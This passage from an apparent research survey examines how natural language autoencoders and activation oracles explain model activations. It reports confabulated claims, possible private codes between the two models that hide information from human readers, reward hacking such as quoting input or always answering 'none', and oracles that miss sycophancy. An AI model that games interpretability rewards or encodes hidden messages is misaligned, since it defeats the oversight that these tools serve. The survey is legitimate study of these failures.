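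The reward for a piece of information also depends on how much of the activation it accounts for, which may have little to do with its importance to a researcher. If a secret word accounted for 1% of the variance, naming it would raise the FVE by at most 0.01. Repeating the last word of the input can raise it much more. When a researcher trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B with a penalty for length, the strongest penalty shortened the explanations to a few words. Those words usually repeated the end of the input text, so they told a reader who had the text nothing new.

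### What Anthropic found during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain. Another model tried to answer questions from the explanations alone. Its performance rose over the course of NLA training in all five settings, though some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on classification with the Opus 4.6 NLA. They note that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all of these tasks, so the scores mainly show whether one NLA is more informative than another.

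False claims about the input text were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat through training. Writing quality fell steadily, which did not surprise the researchers because they had not rewarded it.

They also tried to detect false claims by deleting one claim at a time from an explanation and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences hold on average but are noisy within a single transcript, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any one claim.

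Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to replace false claims with true ones, as it might if true claims help more, but they did not see this happen. This may be because the verbaliser can only replace a false detail with a true one if the activation contains the true one. In the earlier example of the Korean historical records, the activation may have carried the theme but not the name of any source. The invented chronicle would still increase the reward by pointing the reconstructor towards the right theme, and the reward would include no penalty for the invention.

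The warm start may teach this habit. Claude sees the whole passage when it writes the training descriptions, and its instructions encourage specific examples from the text. The verbaliser has to imitate those descriptions from a single activation, which may not hold the details. Bauer and colleagues suspected the same problem in LatentQA.

### Does training make confabulation worse?

Other teams have found that false claims become more common during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reran Anthropic's recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A judge checked each claim against the text the target model had read up to that point. The researchers combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects into a single index, which rose with FVE on all three models, with correlations of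 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90.

The explanations became more informative at the same time. The researchers paired closely related texts that had different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They then measured the ratio between the probability a reader model gave to the correct answer when it had the right explanation and the probability it gave when it had the other text's explanation. This ratio grew during training, so the explanations conveyed more than the general topic.

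They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released:

| Target model | Correct classifications from the explanation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

One explanation from a Qwen NLA is both useful and false. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly refers to somebody's "actual full name", but gives the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader could learn from it that the text reveals a person's real name, but not what the name is.

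In the summer of 2026, researchers did a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's code, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how true it was of the input text. The share of claims the researchers called plausible fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training, while the FVE reached 0.70.

These results do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's flat rate, because the experiments differ. Anthropic measured it on Claude models, which are far more capable than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and may hold more detail in each activation. Claude's explanations can run to about 500 tokens, compared with a limit of 150 in both sets of reruns. The training data, the judges and the rules for counting a claim as false also differed. For example, a judge that sees only the text up to the activation may count a reasonable guess about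 the next words as unsupported.

The comparison shows that FVE cannot rank NLAs by truthfulness. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of about 0.61, below the Qwen run's 0.70. Yet the text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details.

### What if the warm start is false?

The main aim of the Qwen2.5-7B experiment was to find out how much an NLA depends on the descriptions Claude writes for the warm start. If the trained NLA merely repeated Claude's guesses, researchers could skip the NLA and ask Claude.

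The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every description. After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably ended its explanations this way. Joint training removed the sentence in fewer than 100 iterations, about an eighth of the run. They then had Claude add expressions of love for Carthage throughout the descriptions, for instance by comparing a list in the text to the city's merchant networks. These references took slightly longer to disappear. After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did.

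This is encouraging, and the reward explains why it happened. Explanations had a length limit, and praise of Carthage takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. Reconstruction training should remove any remark that is the same for every activation, but the reward gives no comparable incentive to remove a false statement that varies with the input.

To test that, the researchers asked Claude for descriptions that were related to the text but entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The results were as follows:

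| Warm-start descriptions | FVE using Claude's own descriptions | Final FVE of the NLA | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Related but false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

At first, the reconstructor recovered activations much less accurately from false descriptions. By the end of joint training, this gap had almost closed, although 99.3% of the claims were still implausible. A researcher who saw only the two final FVEs would have little reason to prefer the normal NLA.

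Part of the explanation may be that the false descriptions were partly true. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it invented everything else. The end of an explanation matters most for reconstruction. In an experiment with Anthropic's NLA for Gemma-3-12B, removing the last paragraph, which describes the final token, did far more damage than removing the two paragraphs before it. When the Qwen team kept only the last paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, the resulting NLA reached 0.67.

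The false claims may also have carried information. Claude made up claims that were related to the text, so a reconstructor could learn which kinds of false claim go with which kinds of passage. An NLA trained this way would resemble the swapped code described earlier, with consistent falsehoods in place of descriptions. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these factors contributes.

In a quick follow-up, the warm start trained a verbaliser to quote the last 64 tokens of the input instead of describing them. It quoted poorly, and its FVE after the warm start was only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a normal NLA. Joint training raised its FVE to 0.67, level with the normal NLA. Given a text about paleo recipes, it wrote a passage on the same topic that ended on the right word but was otherwise invented. Descriptions, falsehoods and imitation quotations therefore all led to an FVE of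 about 0.7, and the warm start largely determined which of them the verbaliser produced. All of these runs used one small model.

### Do the two models develop a private code?

A false claim can survive training because the reconstructor either ignores it or has come to rely on it. The second case is a hidden encoding, in which the words give the reconstructor information that a human reader would not get from them.

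In an extreme case from Anthropic's early experiments, some runs without a warm start degenerated into garbled text even as their FVE rose. The warm start prevented this, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably bring the garbled text back.

The researchers looked for subtler codes by rewriting explanations and measuring the effect on the FVE. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the explanations or removing their contradictions lowered it much more, but these changes also remove information. They concluded there was little evidence of hidden encoding.

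These tests are good at finding codes that rely on how a text is written, such as the order of its points or an odd choice of synonym. They would miss a code made of ordinary false statements. For example, if "moon" stands for "tree", a French translation will contain "lune", and a reconstructor that understands French can decode it just as well.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested for codes of this kind in a small artificial setting. The texts were stories and marketplace scenes made by filling in templates, so the correct content was always known. For each claim in an explanation, Dingeto swapped in a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. If it did, the reconstruction depended on the claim, whether or not the claim was true.

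In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. In one case, the wording concerned a blank that came after the activation in the text, so the activation could not have contained the answer. To check whether the wording was a code that only the two models shared, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. For the blanks with suspected codes, the share of claims that mattered to reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still mattered, so the drop was not simply due to the new reconstructor being worse.

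The setting is far simpler than ordinary text, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's NLAs contain such codes. But researchers could also run the test with a separate reconstructor on these NLAs, to check for codes that paraphrasing can miss.

Dingeto also audited Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by altering 1,517 specific claims, one at a time. Only about 2% of the alterations noticeably worsened the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is present. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relied more on the general subject than on particular facts.

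Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. A researcher working with Qwen3.6-27B replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation with others of the same kind, and the FVE fell by 0.219 on average. Replacing the topics and styles while keeping these specifics lowered it by only 0.072. About 90% of the specifics were not supported by the input, so the reconstructor was relying heavily on false details. The difference between the two drops was even larger on Anthropic's released NLAs.

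Both results could be right. Dingeto changed one claim at a time, so the remaining claims may have compensated. Changing every name at once removes that redundancy and may also alter the words quoted from the end of the input, which matter most. In either case, a claim's effect on the reconstruction is not evidence that the claim is true.

### Can a better reward fix this?

The researcher who swapped the names then added a second term to the reward. A program lists the names, numbers and other specifics in the explanation, and the score is the share of them that it finds in the input text. If an explanation mentions Jake and the number 17, and the text contains only Jake, the score is 0.5.

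| Further training steps | Share of specifics found in the input | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

The share of supported specifics more than tripled, and the FVE hardly changed. A panel of ten LLM judges preferred the new explanations to the old ones 83.6% of the time. Explanations from reconstruction training alone had won only 54.5% of such comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. So at least in this run, the verbaliser could write more accurate details and still reconstruct the activation about as well.

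String matching rewards the verbaliser for repeating the input, which is a step towards text inversion. A match also doesn't show whether the target model is using the name, and the score penalises true claims about anything that isn't in the text. For a Taboo model whose prompt never mentions a tree, the correct answer "tree" would score zero. The rise in the matching score is also partly expected, because training optimised for it. The results come from one person's run on one model.

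Anthropic's NLAs already copy some of their input, occasionally quoting whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the NLAs cannot copy all of it, because the training passages exceed the maximum length of an explanation. The researchers think describing the model's processing may be a better use of limited space than quoting, but they have not shown this.

Dingeto tried to reward grounding directly, where grounding means that the reconstruction depends on what the explanation claims. Selecting the best samples and training with GRPO both raised the score used as the reward, but an independent audit of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbaliser had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units being scored.

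A penalty on length is simpler. In the experiment on Qwen3-8B, a mild penalty made explanations 28% shorter without lowering the FVE, and a slightly stronger one made them about 40% shorter but lowered the FVE by 0.015. Some of the reduction came from terser wording, so it isn't clear how many useless claims disappeared. The researcher did not measure whether the remaining claims were more often true.

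*Understanding Confabulation* proposes changing what the reconstructor has to predict. In a standard NLA it makes a single guess, so the best possible score for an explanation $z$ depends only on the average $\mu(z)$ of the activations that fit it. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the explanation "north or south" halves the possibilities. But north and south average to zero, as do all four directions, so the lowest possible error is 2 with or without the explanation. The verbaliser therefore gets no reward for a correct and useful statement.

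The researchers' alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and has the reconstructor remove it with the help of the explanation. If the noisy version lies between north and east, an explanation that narrows the original to north or south lets the reconstructor identify it as north. The verbaliser's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes noise at many different levels, so the verbaliser can earn credit for ruling out possibilities.

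The paper's comparison found that Flow-NLA was about as useful as the standard method and confabulated less:

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims were still unsupported. The swapping argument applies to Flow-NLA too, because a reconstructor can use a consistent false code as easily to remove noise as to make a single guess. The researchers accept that their reward may still favour unsupported wording. They considered adding supervision from the source text, but this would pull explanations away from what the activation alone contains.

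Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model, not the reward. While the target model trains, small linear classifiers try to predict chosen facts from its activations, and the target model learns to keep those facts easy to predict. In the artificial setting, the explanations from newly trained NLAs then gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the improvement was only partial. The NLA's statements about the chosen content were true 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never for a control.

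A linear probe did better on the same model. In Dingeto's test, a freshly trained probe scoring the NLA's claims ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it. The probe reads the activation directly, so the verbaliser cannot influence it by choosing different words. But someone has to decide in advance which facts to make readable, and know the correct answers while the target model is training.

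## Which claims can be checked because researchers planted the answer?

Researchers know the right answer to a question about a model's internal state if they put that state there themselves. They can hide an instruction in the prompt, train a secret into the weights, or add a vector to the activations, then compare the explainer's answer with what they planted. Often a simple program can do this, so nobody has to judge whether the answer is plausible. The reward can still be wrong if the planted fact never reaches the activation that the explainer reads, or if the explainer can get the answer from somewhere else.

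### Instructions hidden in the prompt

LatentQA is part of the training data for the first activation oracles. It plants an instruction, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a control prompt. Karvonen and colleagues give the example question "What is the assistant's tone?" and the answer "Formal and professional".

How much this tests depends on where the activations come from. Karvonen and colleagues took them from the instruction, from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. With activations from the instruction, the oracle can simply recover the instruction's words. With activations from a reply full of "Arrr", it only has to recognise pirate talk. The user's message is a better source because its wording does not reveal the instruction.

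Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle on this dataset alone. On three tests of extracting secrets, it did about as well as the best earlier methods for reading a model's internals, but it was sensitive to the training settings. In one test, the target model assumes that every user has the same gender and denies knowing it. The oracle named that gender 91% of the time with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best, compared with 50% for guessing.

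Bauer and colleagues suspect that LatentQA teaches the oracle to guess. Suppose, for example, the control prompt contains a dozen instructions and the question is about the ninth. The activations may not hold the answer, but the label is still a specific statement and the loss doesn't reward "I can't tell", so the oracle does best by giving the most common answer for prompts of that kind. Bauer and colleagues also object that o1, now an outdated model, wrote the questions.

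Anthropic also used LatentQA to fine-tune natural language autoencoders for conversation, and Bauer and colleagues expect a better dataset to help there too. They suggest, for example, writing questions about topics that recur across many explanations of the same activation, though an explainer can repeat a false claim as consistently as a true one.

### Secrets trained into the weights

The prompts given to the Taboo models don't contain the answer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret word. The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but never the word, so each model had to infer it. The claim to check is a single word, so a program can compare it with the secret word.

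When the researchers asked for the word directly, the models never gave it. The logit lens found it in 16.5% of attempts, but another language model that read only the hints guessed it in 54.5%. An explainer could therefore score well by recovering the hints from the activations and guessing the word from them, without finding any representation of the word.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by simply asking for the word in their prompts. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can also create a subtler shortcut, by leaving traces of the subject in the model's activations on unrelated text. This would make the secret unusually easy to read, so they tested Taboo models whose training data was 90% ordinary chat. If these models were used for reinforcement learning, an explainer could memorise the 20 words and be right 5% of the time by picking one at random, so a fair test needs new words.

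Li and colleagues used PersonaQA, a test with invented biographies, to detect an explainer guessing from people's names. The original is not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built a version with shuffled attributes, covering 100 people with 500 biographies and interviews per person. The target model receives only "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle has to identify what she likes to eat.

On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% for a fully trained one. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. These low scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows what a perfect reader would score. The fine-tuned models answer more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but do little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. On a related dataset, Li and colleagues' linear probes reached only 25%. A model may have learned that Maria Silva likes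 pizza without representing it when it reads her name. In that case, rewarding the answer "pizza" would teach the explainer to guess, as some LatentQA questions may.

### Concepts injected into activations

Concept injection puts the planted state directly into the model's activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it to test whether models can report on themselves, without a separate explainer. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activation on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words to get a vector for the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations while it read the question and wrote its answer.

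When researchers injected a known concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. An LLM judge graded the answers, but it only had to compare each one with a known word. This check covers only part of the answer. In one case, the model called the injected thought "overly intense", which the experiment cannot confirm.

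The injected vector can also make a model say the word, and the model can then work out what happened by reading its own output. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, mentioned amphitheaters in the next sentence, and then changed its answer. Lindsey counted a success only when the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a stricter design, which injects the concept during the first turn of a conversation and removes it before the question, so the transcript is the same with and without an injection.

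Injections can also bias a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that they made Llama-3.1-8B more inclined to say "Yes" to anything. The shift on "Did you detect an injected thought?" matched the shift on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, with a correlation of 0.999. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no such bias.

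A model that detects an injected concept may still fail to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of the injections but never named more than 13.9% correctly. When it named a specific wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Rewarding detection alone could therefore train a model to detect injections well without identifying their content.

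Researchers can also check localisation, in which the model has to identify which of several sentences received the injection. This removes the bias towards "Yes", because every answer is a position. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports up to 88% accuracy with ten sentences, where chance is 10%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds trials without an injection, where the right answer is "none", and shuffles the labels. All three models still located injections better than chance, but their accuracy on both kinds of trial varied a lot with the choice and order of the labels.

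Training helps models detect and name injected concepts. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on examples with 500 concepts. On 121 new concepts, the best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2%, with no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites this result to support its finding that models have more of this ability than they show by default. However, the training can harm other abilities. Gemma 2 9B's score on a school maths test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

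### The injection task as reinforcement learning

Rivera and Africa used supervised learning, but it is easy to turn this task into one for reinforcement learning. Suppose that the target model reads the same neutral sentence on every trial. On some trials, we inject one of 50 equally likely concepts, and on the rest we inject nothing. An activation oracle receives activations from a later layer and has to name the concept or answer "none". A program scores its answer:

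- A correct name or a correct "none" earns 1 point.
- A wrong name, or "none" when there was an injection, earns 0.
- Naming a concept when there was no injection costs 1 point.

Let $p$ be the share of trials with an injection, $a$ the share of injections that the oracle names correctly, and $f$ the share of clean trials on which it raises a false alarm. Its average reward is

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-2f)$$

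Here is what different oracles would earn:

| Oracle | Injection on 10% of trials | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "none" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Always names the same concept | −0.90 | −0.49 | −0.08 |
| Names 20% of injections, no false alarms | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Names 71%, no false alarms | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Names 71%, false alarms on 20% of clean trials | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

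Since the text never changes, an oracle that ignores the activations can do no better than the best constant answer. This is the main advantage over an LLM judge that is given only the text, which can reward guessing more than reading the activations.

Scores still depend on the base rate of injections. When injections are rare, always answering "none" earns 0.90, far more than the oracle in the last row, even though that oracle reads most injections correctly. The oracle earns more only if more than about 36% of trials have an injection. When injections are very common, always answering "none" earns little, but so does answering cautiously. An oracle that names 71% of injections and never answers "none" would still earn 0.54 in the last column. If "none" were one of 51 equally likely answers, always giving it would earn only 0.02.

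An oracle could also get stuck on "none" at the start of training. Let $q$ be the probability that its best guess is right, and $n$ the probability that there was no injection. Naming a concept scores $q - n$ on average and "none" scores $n$, so naming a concept is better only if $q > 2n$. At a base rate of 50%, an oracle that cannot yet read anything has $q = 0.01$ and $n = 0.5$, so it quickly learns to say "none". Once it names the right concept in only 1% of its samples, a group of eight samples contains a correct name about 8% of the time. In most other groups every answer is "none", so all the scores are equal and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

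If "none" always scored 0, an oracle that gave only that answer would earn nothing at any base rate. But "none" would still be the safest choice for an oracle that can't read the activations, because naming a concept at random loses points on average. Supervised training on known injections is a better start, since the oracle would then name some concepts correctly and the reward could reinforce those answers.

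A model can also collapse into reporting injections that aren't there. When Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B on injections a quarter of the way through its layers, it claimed to detect one on every clean input. Only an eighth of their training examples had no injection at all, but they don't establish whether this caused the false detections.

The trials also need decoys, because otherwise an oracle could learn to detect any large disturbance and then guess a popular word. Rivera and Africa included random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, and Gemma correctly rejected 94% of them in testing. When each concept is injected equally often, always guessing the same word, such as "apple", is correct for at most 2% of injections.

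### Directions that already have labels

Interpretability researchers have collected many vectors paired with descriptions, which can serve as training data. Some of these vectors come from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it.

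Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, used such pairs to train an adapter while keeping the language model itself frozen. The adapter converts a vector $h$ into an input that the model can describe. The simplest useful version is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector that is the same for every input. For Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 4,097 trainable numbers.

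A description of what a vector means can be checked when researchers made the vector from a known topic. For vectors made from about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, a program checks whether the description matches the right topic more closely than any other. Each method had six attempts per vector. The simple adapter succeeded on 79.4% of new topics, compared with 1.3% without training. Replacing $\alpha$ with a full matrix raised this to 93.7%.

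The labels for sparse autoencoder features are less trustworthy, because the language model that wrote them was guessing from examples. Pepper and colleagues tested labels by having a model write texts to match each one and measuring how often those texts activated the feature. One feature's label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which it shared with dozens of others, scored 2%. The adapter's description of the same feature, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", scored 100%. On features of Llama-3.3-70B that were not in the training data, the adapter's descriptions averaged 69.7% and the original labels 50.0%. An explainer can therefore describe features more accurately than its noisy training labels do, and a reward for matching those labels would sometimes penalise the better description.

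An adapter can take a shortcut by learning what labels usually look like. The constant vector $b$ accounts for about 85% of the improvement in the training objective, even though it contains no information about the particular input. When the adapter receives a vector of zeros, it produces generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. A large adapter can also memorise its training data. With a full-matrix adapter, the loss on autoencoder features fell to 0.64 on the training data but stayed at 1.74 on new features. The simple adapter has too few parameters to memorise in this way.

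### Preferences trained in as numbers

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted a more detailed state in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light. They then fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each chooser. The training data showed which condo Macbeth preferred but not the weights behind his choice.

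The researchers first checked that the models had adopted the planted weights. They estimated each model's actual weights from thousands of new choices, and these estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively.

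The random weights make it hard for a model to get this far by common sense, such as by assuming that Macbeth likes natural light because most people do. He is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers also asked the original models the same questions, and those models' answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

Further fine-tuning on correct reports for half of the choosers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the first round of fine-tuning may have separately taught the models to describe themselves correctly. A model could then give an accurate report without using the process that makes its choices. To test for this, researchers would have to change that process and check whether the reports change to match.

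### Programs compiled into a transformer

Small artificial transformers give researchers the most control. Tracr, a 2023 compiler, turns a short program into transformer weights, so its user knows what each layer computes. One program reads a string of letters and calculates the fraction of letters up to each position that are "x". For the string "x a c x", the values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A checker can compare an explainer's claim about any of these values with the value from the program.

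The shortcut is again text inversion, since anyone who can recover the string can calculate the fraction. Researchers can block it by changing the activation so that it no longer matches the text. For example, they could run the model on "x x x a", where the last value is 3/4, and copy that value into the last position of the first run. The fraction calculated from the text is still 1/2, but the right answer is now 3/4.

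Compiled weights look very different from those that ordinary training produces. The small transformers in InterpBench (2024) are a compromise. They learned their weights by gradient descent, but their training also required that swapping an internal value have the same effect as swapping the matching variable in a known algorithm. Neither compiled models nor InterpBench models can hold a conversation, so an explainer for them cannot start as a copy of the target, as an activation oracle does. It would have to learn from scratch what their activations mean, and that knowledge might be of little use on a language model.

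### Which of these have supplied a reward?

Most of this work uses planted answers only for testing or supervised training. Karvonen and colleagues used Taboo and PersonaQA only as tests, and Tracr and InterpBench were built to evaluate interpretability methods. LatentQA, the injection experiments by Rivera and Africa and by Hahami and colleagues, the vector-label adapters and the decision weights all involved supervised training. The introspection adapters described earlier are the exception, because their DPO stage compared reports with planted behaviours. Bauer and colleagues included Taboo in their benchmark, but their reinforcement learning used a rubric instead of planted answers.

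When the right answer is known, supervised training is simpler than reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning can have two advantages. Its reward can accept any correct wording, whereas supervised training favours the wording of its examples. The reward can also set how heavily to penalise false alarms, as in the injection task. Pepper and colleagues propose using their feature test as a reward, which they call "RL from internal rewards", but they did not try it.

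### Are planted states like natural ones?

The usual objection to all these methods is that a planted state may be easier to read than a natural one, or just different. Lindsey notes that injection puts a model in a situation unlike any in its training or normal use. Karvonen and colleagues similarly note that their fine-tuned models differ from the original in only a few ways, while ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once.

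Plunkett and colleagues tested their models on 100 new choosers whose preferences nobody had planted. Training on planted weights improved the reports about these choosers too, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation here, because a model's natural preferences probably resemble those of most people. But the training examples had random weights, so they shouldn't have taught the models to rely more on common sense.

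Pepper and colleagues tried their adapter on ordinary activations from two-step questions. To complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", a model may first have to identify Plato, who appears in neither the question nor the answer. They had trained the adapter only on topic vectors, yet its descriptions mentioned the intermediate answer for 91.0% of 500 questions, compared with 56.4% without training.

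That figure counts a question as solved if the name appears in any of ten descriptions at any layer and token. On questions that both methods solved, only 4.3% of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the name, so someone who didn't already know the answer might not spot it. The language model that writes the descriptions could also have recovered only the title *The Republic* from the activation and supplied Plato from what it learned in training.

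Other skills carry over poorly. Rivera and Africa's Gemma model detected 89% of concept vectors made by the method used in training. It did equally well on vectors from another method that pointed in similar directions, but detected only between 1% and 9% of vectors whose directions differed more. It had learned to recognise vectors similar to those used in training, and a model's natural states may not resemble them.

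The results for introspection fine-tuning are mixed. Hahami and colleagues trained Llama-1B to identify which of ten sentences had received an injection, which raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. Training also raised its accuracy from 30.2% to 52.2% on a task it had not trained on, identifying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. They describe this as generalisation, although guessing would score 50%. With the best layer and strengths, accuracy on this second task rose from 49.9% to 100%. They did not test naturally occurring states.

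*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* compares the two kinds of state more directly. Oracles could detect a subtle planted vector before it visibly affected the text, but they could not reliably recognise when a model had changed its answer to please the user without mentioning the user in its reasoning. Part of this failure may come from the oracles' tendency to answer "No", which Bauer and colleagues found can hide a usable signal. That would not explain the results on open questions, where the oracle could not identify what the model was confused about when a logic puzzle lacked a key piece of information. It did better at explaining why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, but when the researchers edited the text, they found that its correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords.

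## Which claims can be checked against the model's behaviour or by intervening on it?

Some claims about a naturally occurring state can be checked, even though nobody knows the right answer, because they imply something observable. If an oracle reports that the target model is about to answer "B", researchers can let the model continue and read its answer. If the oracle reports that a hint in the prompt determined the answer, they can delete the hint and run the model again. They can also change the activation. The reward then comes from the outcome, and an LLM judge, if the method needs one, only has to describe text that it can read.

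### Predicting what the model writes

The text around the activation is the easiest thing to predict, and most of the examples that Karvonen and colleagues used to train the first oracles were of this kind. A program can compare the predicted words with the real ones. Predicting the words before the activation is text inversion by design. Predicting the words after it could reveal something about the model's plans, but if the passage comes from the web, the model didn't write those words, and the oracle can do well by recovering the earlier text and guessing how it continues.

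Bauer and colleagues therefore replaced the web passages with the target model's own written reasoning. This change alone raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.274. The questions described earlier, about the unseen remainder of a chain of thought, brought a larger gain, to 0.310.

Activations help with such predictions. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), an oracle had an F1 score of 0.38 when predicting the next tokens in a model's reasoning and 0.45 when predicting the previous tokens. A language model given the same tokens as text scored 0.30 and 0.20. The gap is larger for previous tokens, presumably because the activations carry information from earlier text that the language model did not see.

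Other predictions are narrower. In one of Bauer and colleagues' tests, the researchers interrupt the target model while it is reasoning about a multiple-choice question and force it to answer at once, and the oracle has to predict the answer. In another, the oracle has to name the numbers in an equation from the equation's activations. In a third, it has to predict whether the target model is about to revise its reasoning. Running the target model shows whether the oracle is right in each test, so all three could supply rewards.

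When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. For a single fixed question, a probe is simpler and can't produce made-up details. The reason to use an oracle is to answer questions that nobody has built a probe for, and good scores on narrow tasks don't show that it can. Bauer and colleagues also warn that an oracle can keep getting better at predicting tokens by learning surface patterns in the text, without improving at anything else.

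### Rewarding the right probability

A single continuation can be misleading. Suppose a model, when interrupted, answers "B" 70% of the time and "C" 30% of the time. An oracle that reports "B" will be marked wrong 30% of the time, even though it has identified the most likely answer. The oracle would be more accurate if it reported the probabilities, which researchers can measure by sampling the model repeatedly.

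Claims about what in a prompt caused a behaviour can be checked by editing the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a pipeline in which an AI agent looks for surprising behaviour and tests possible causes this way. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the original names were misleading the model.

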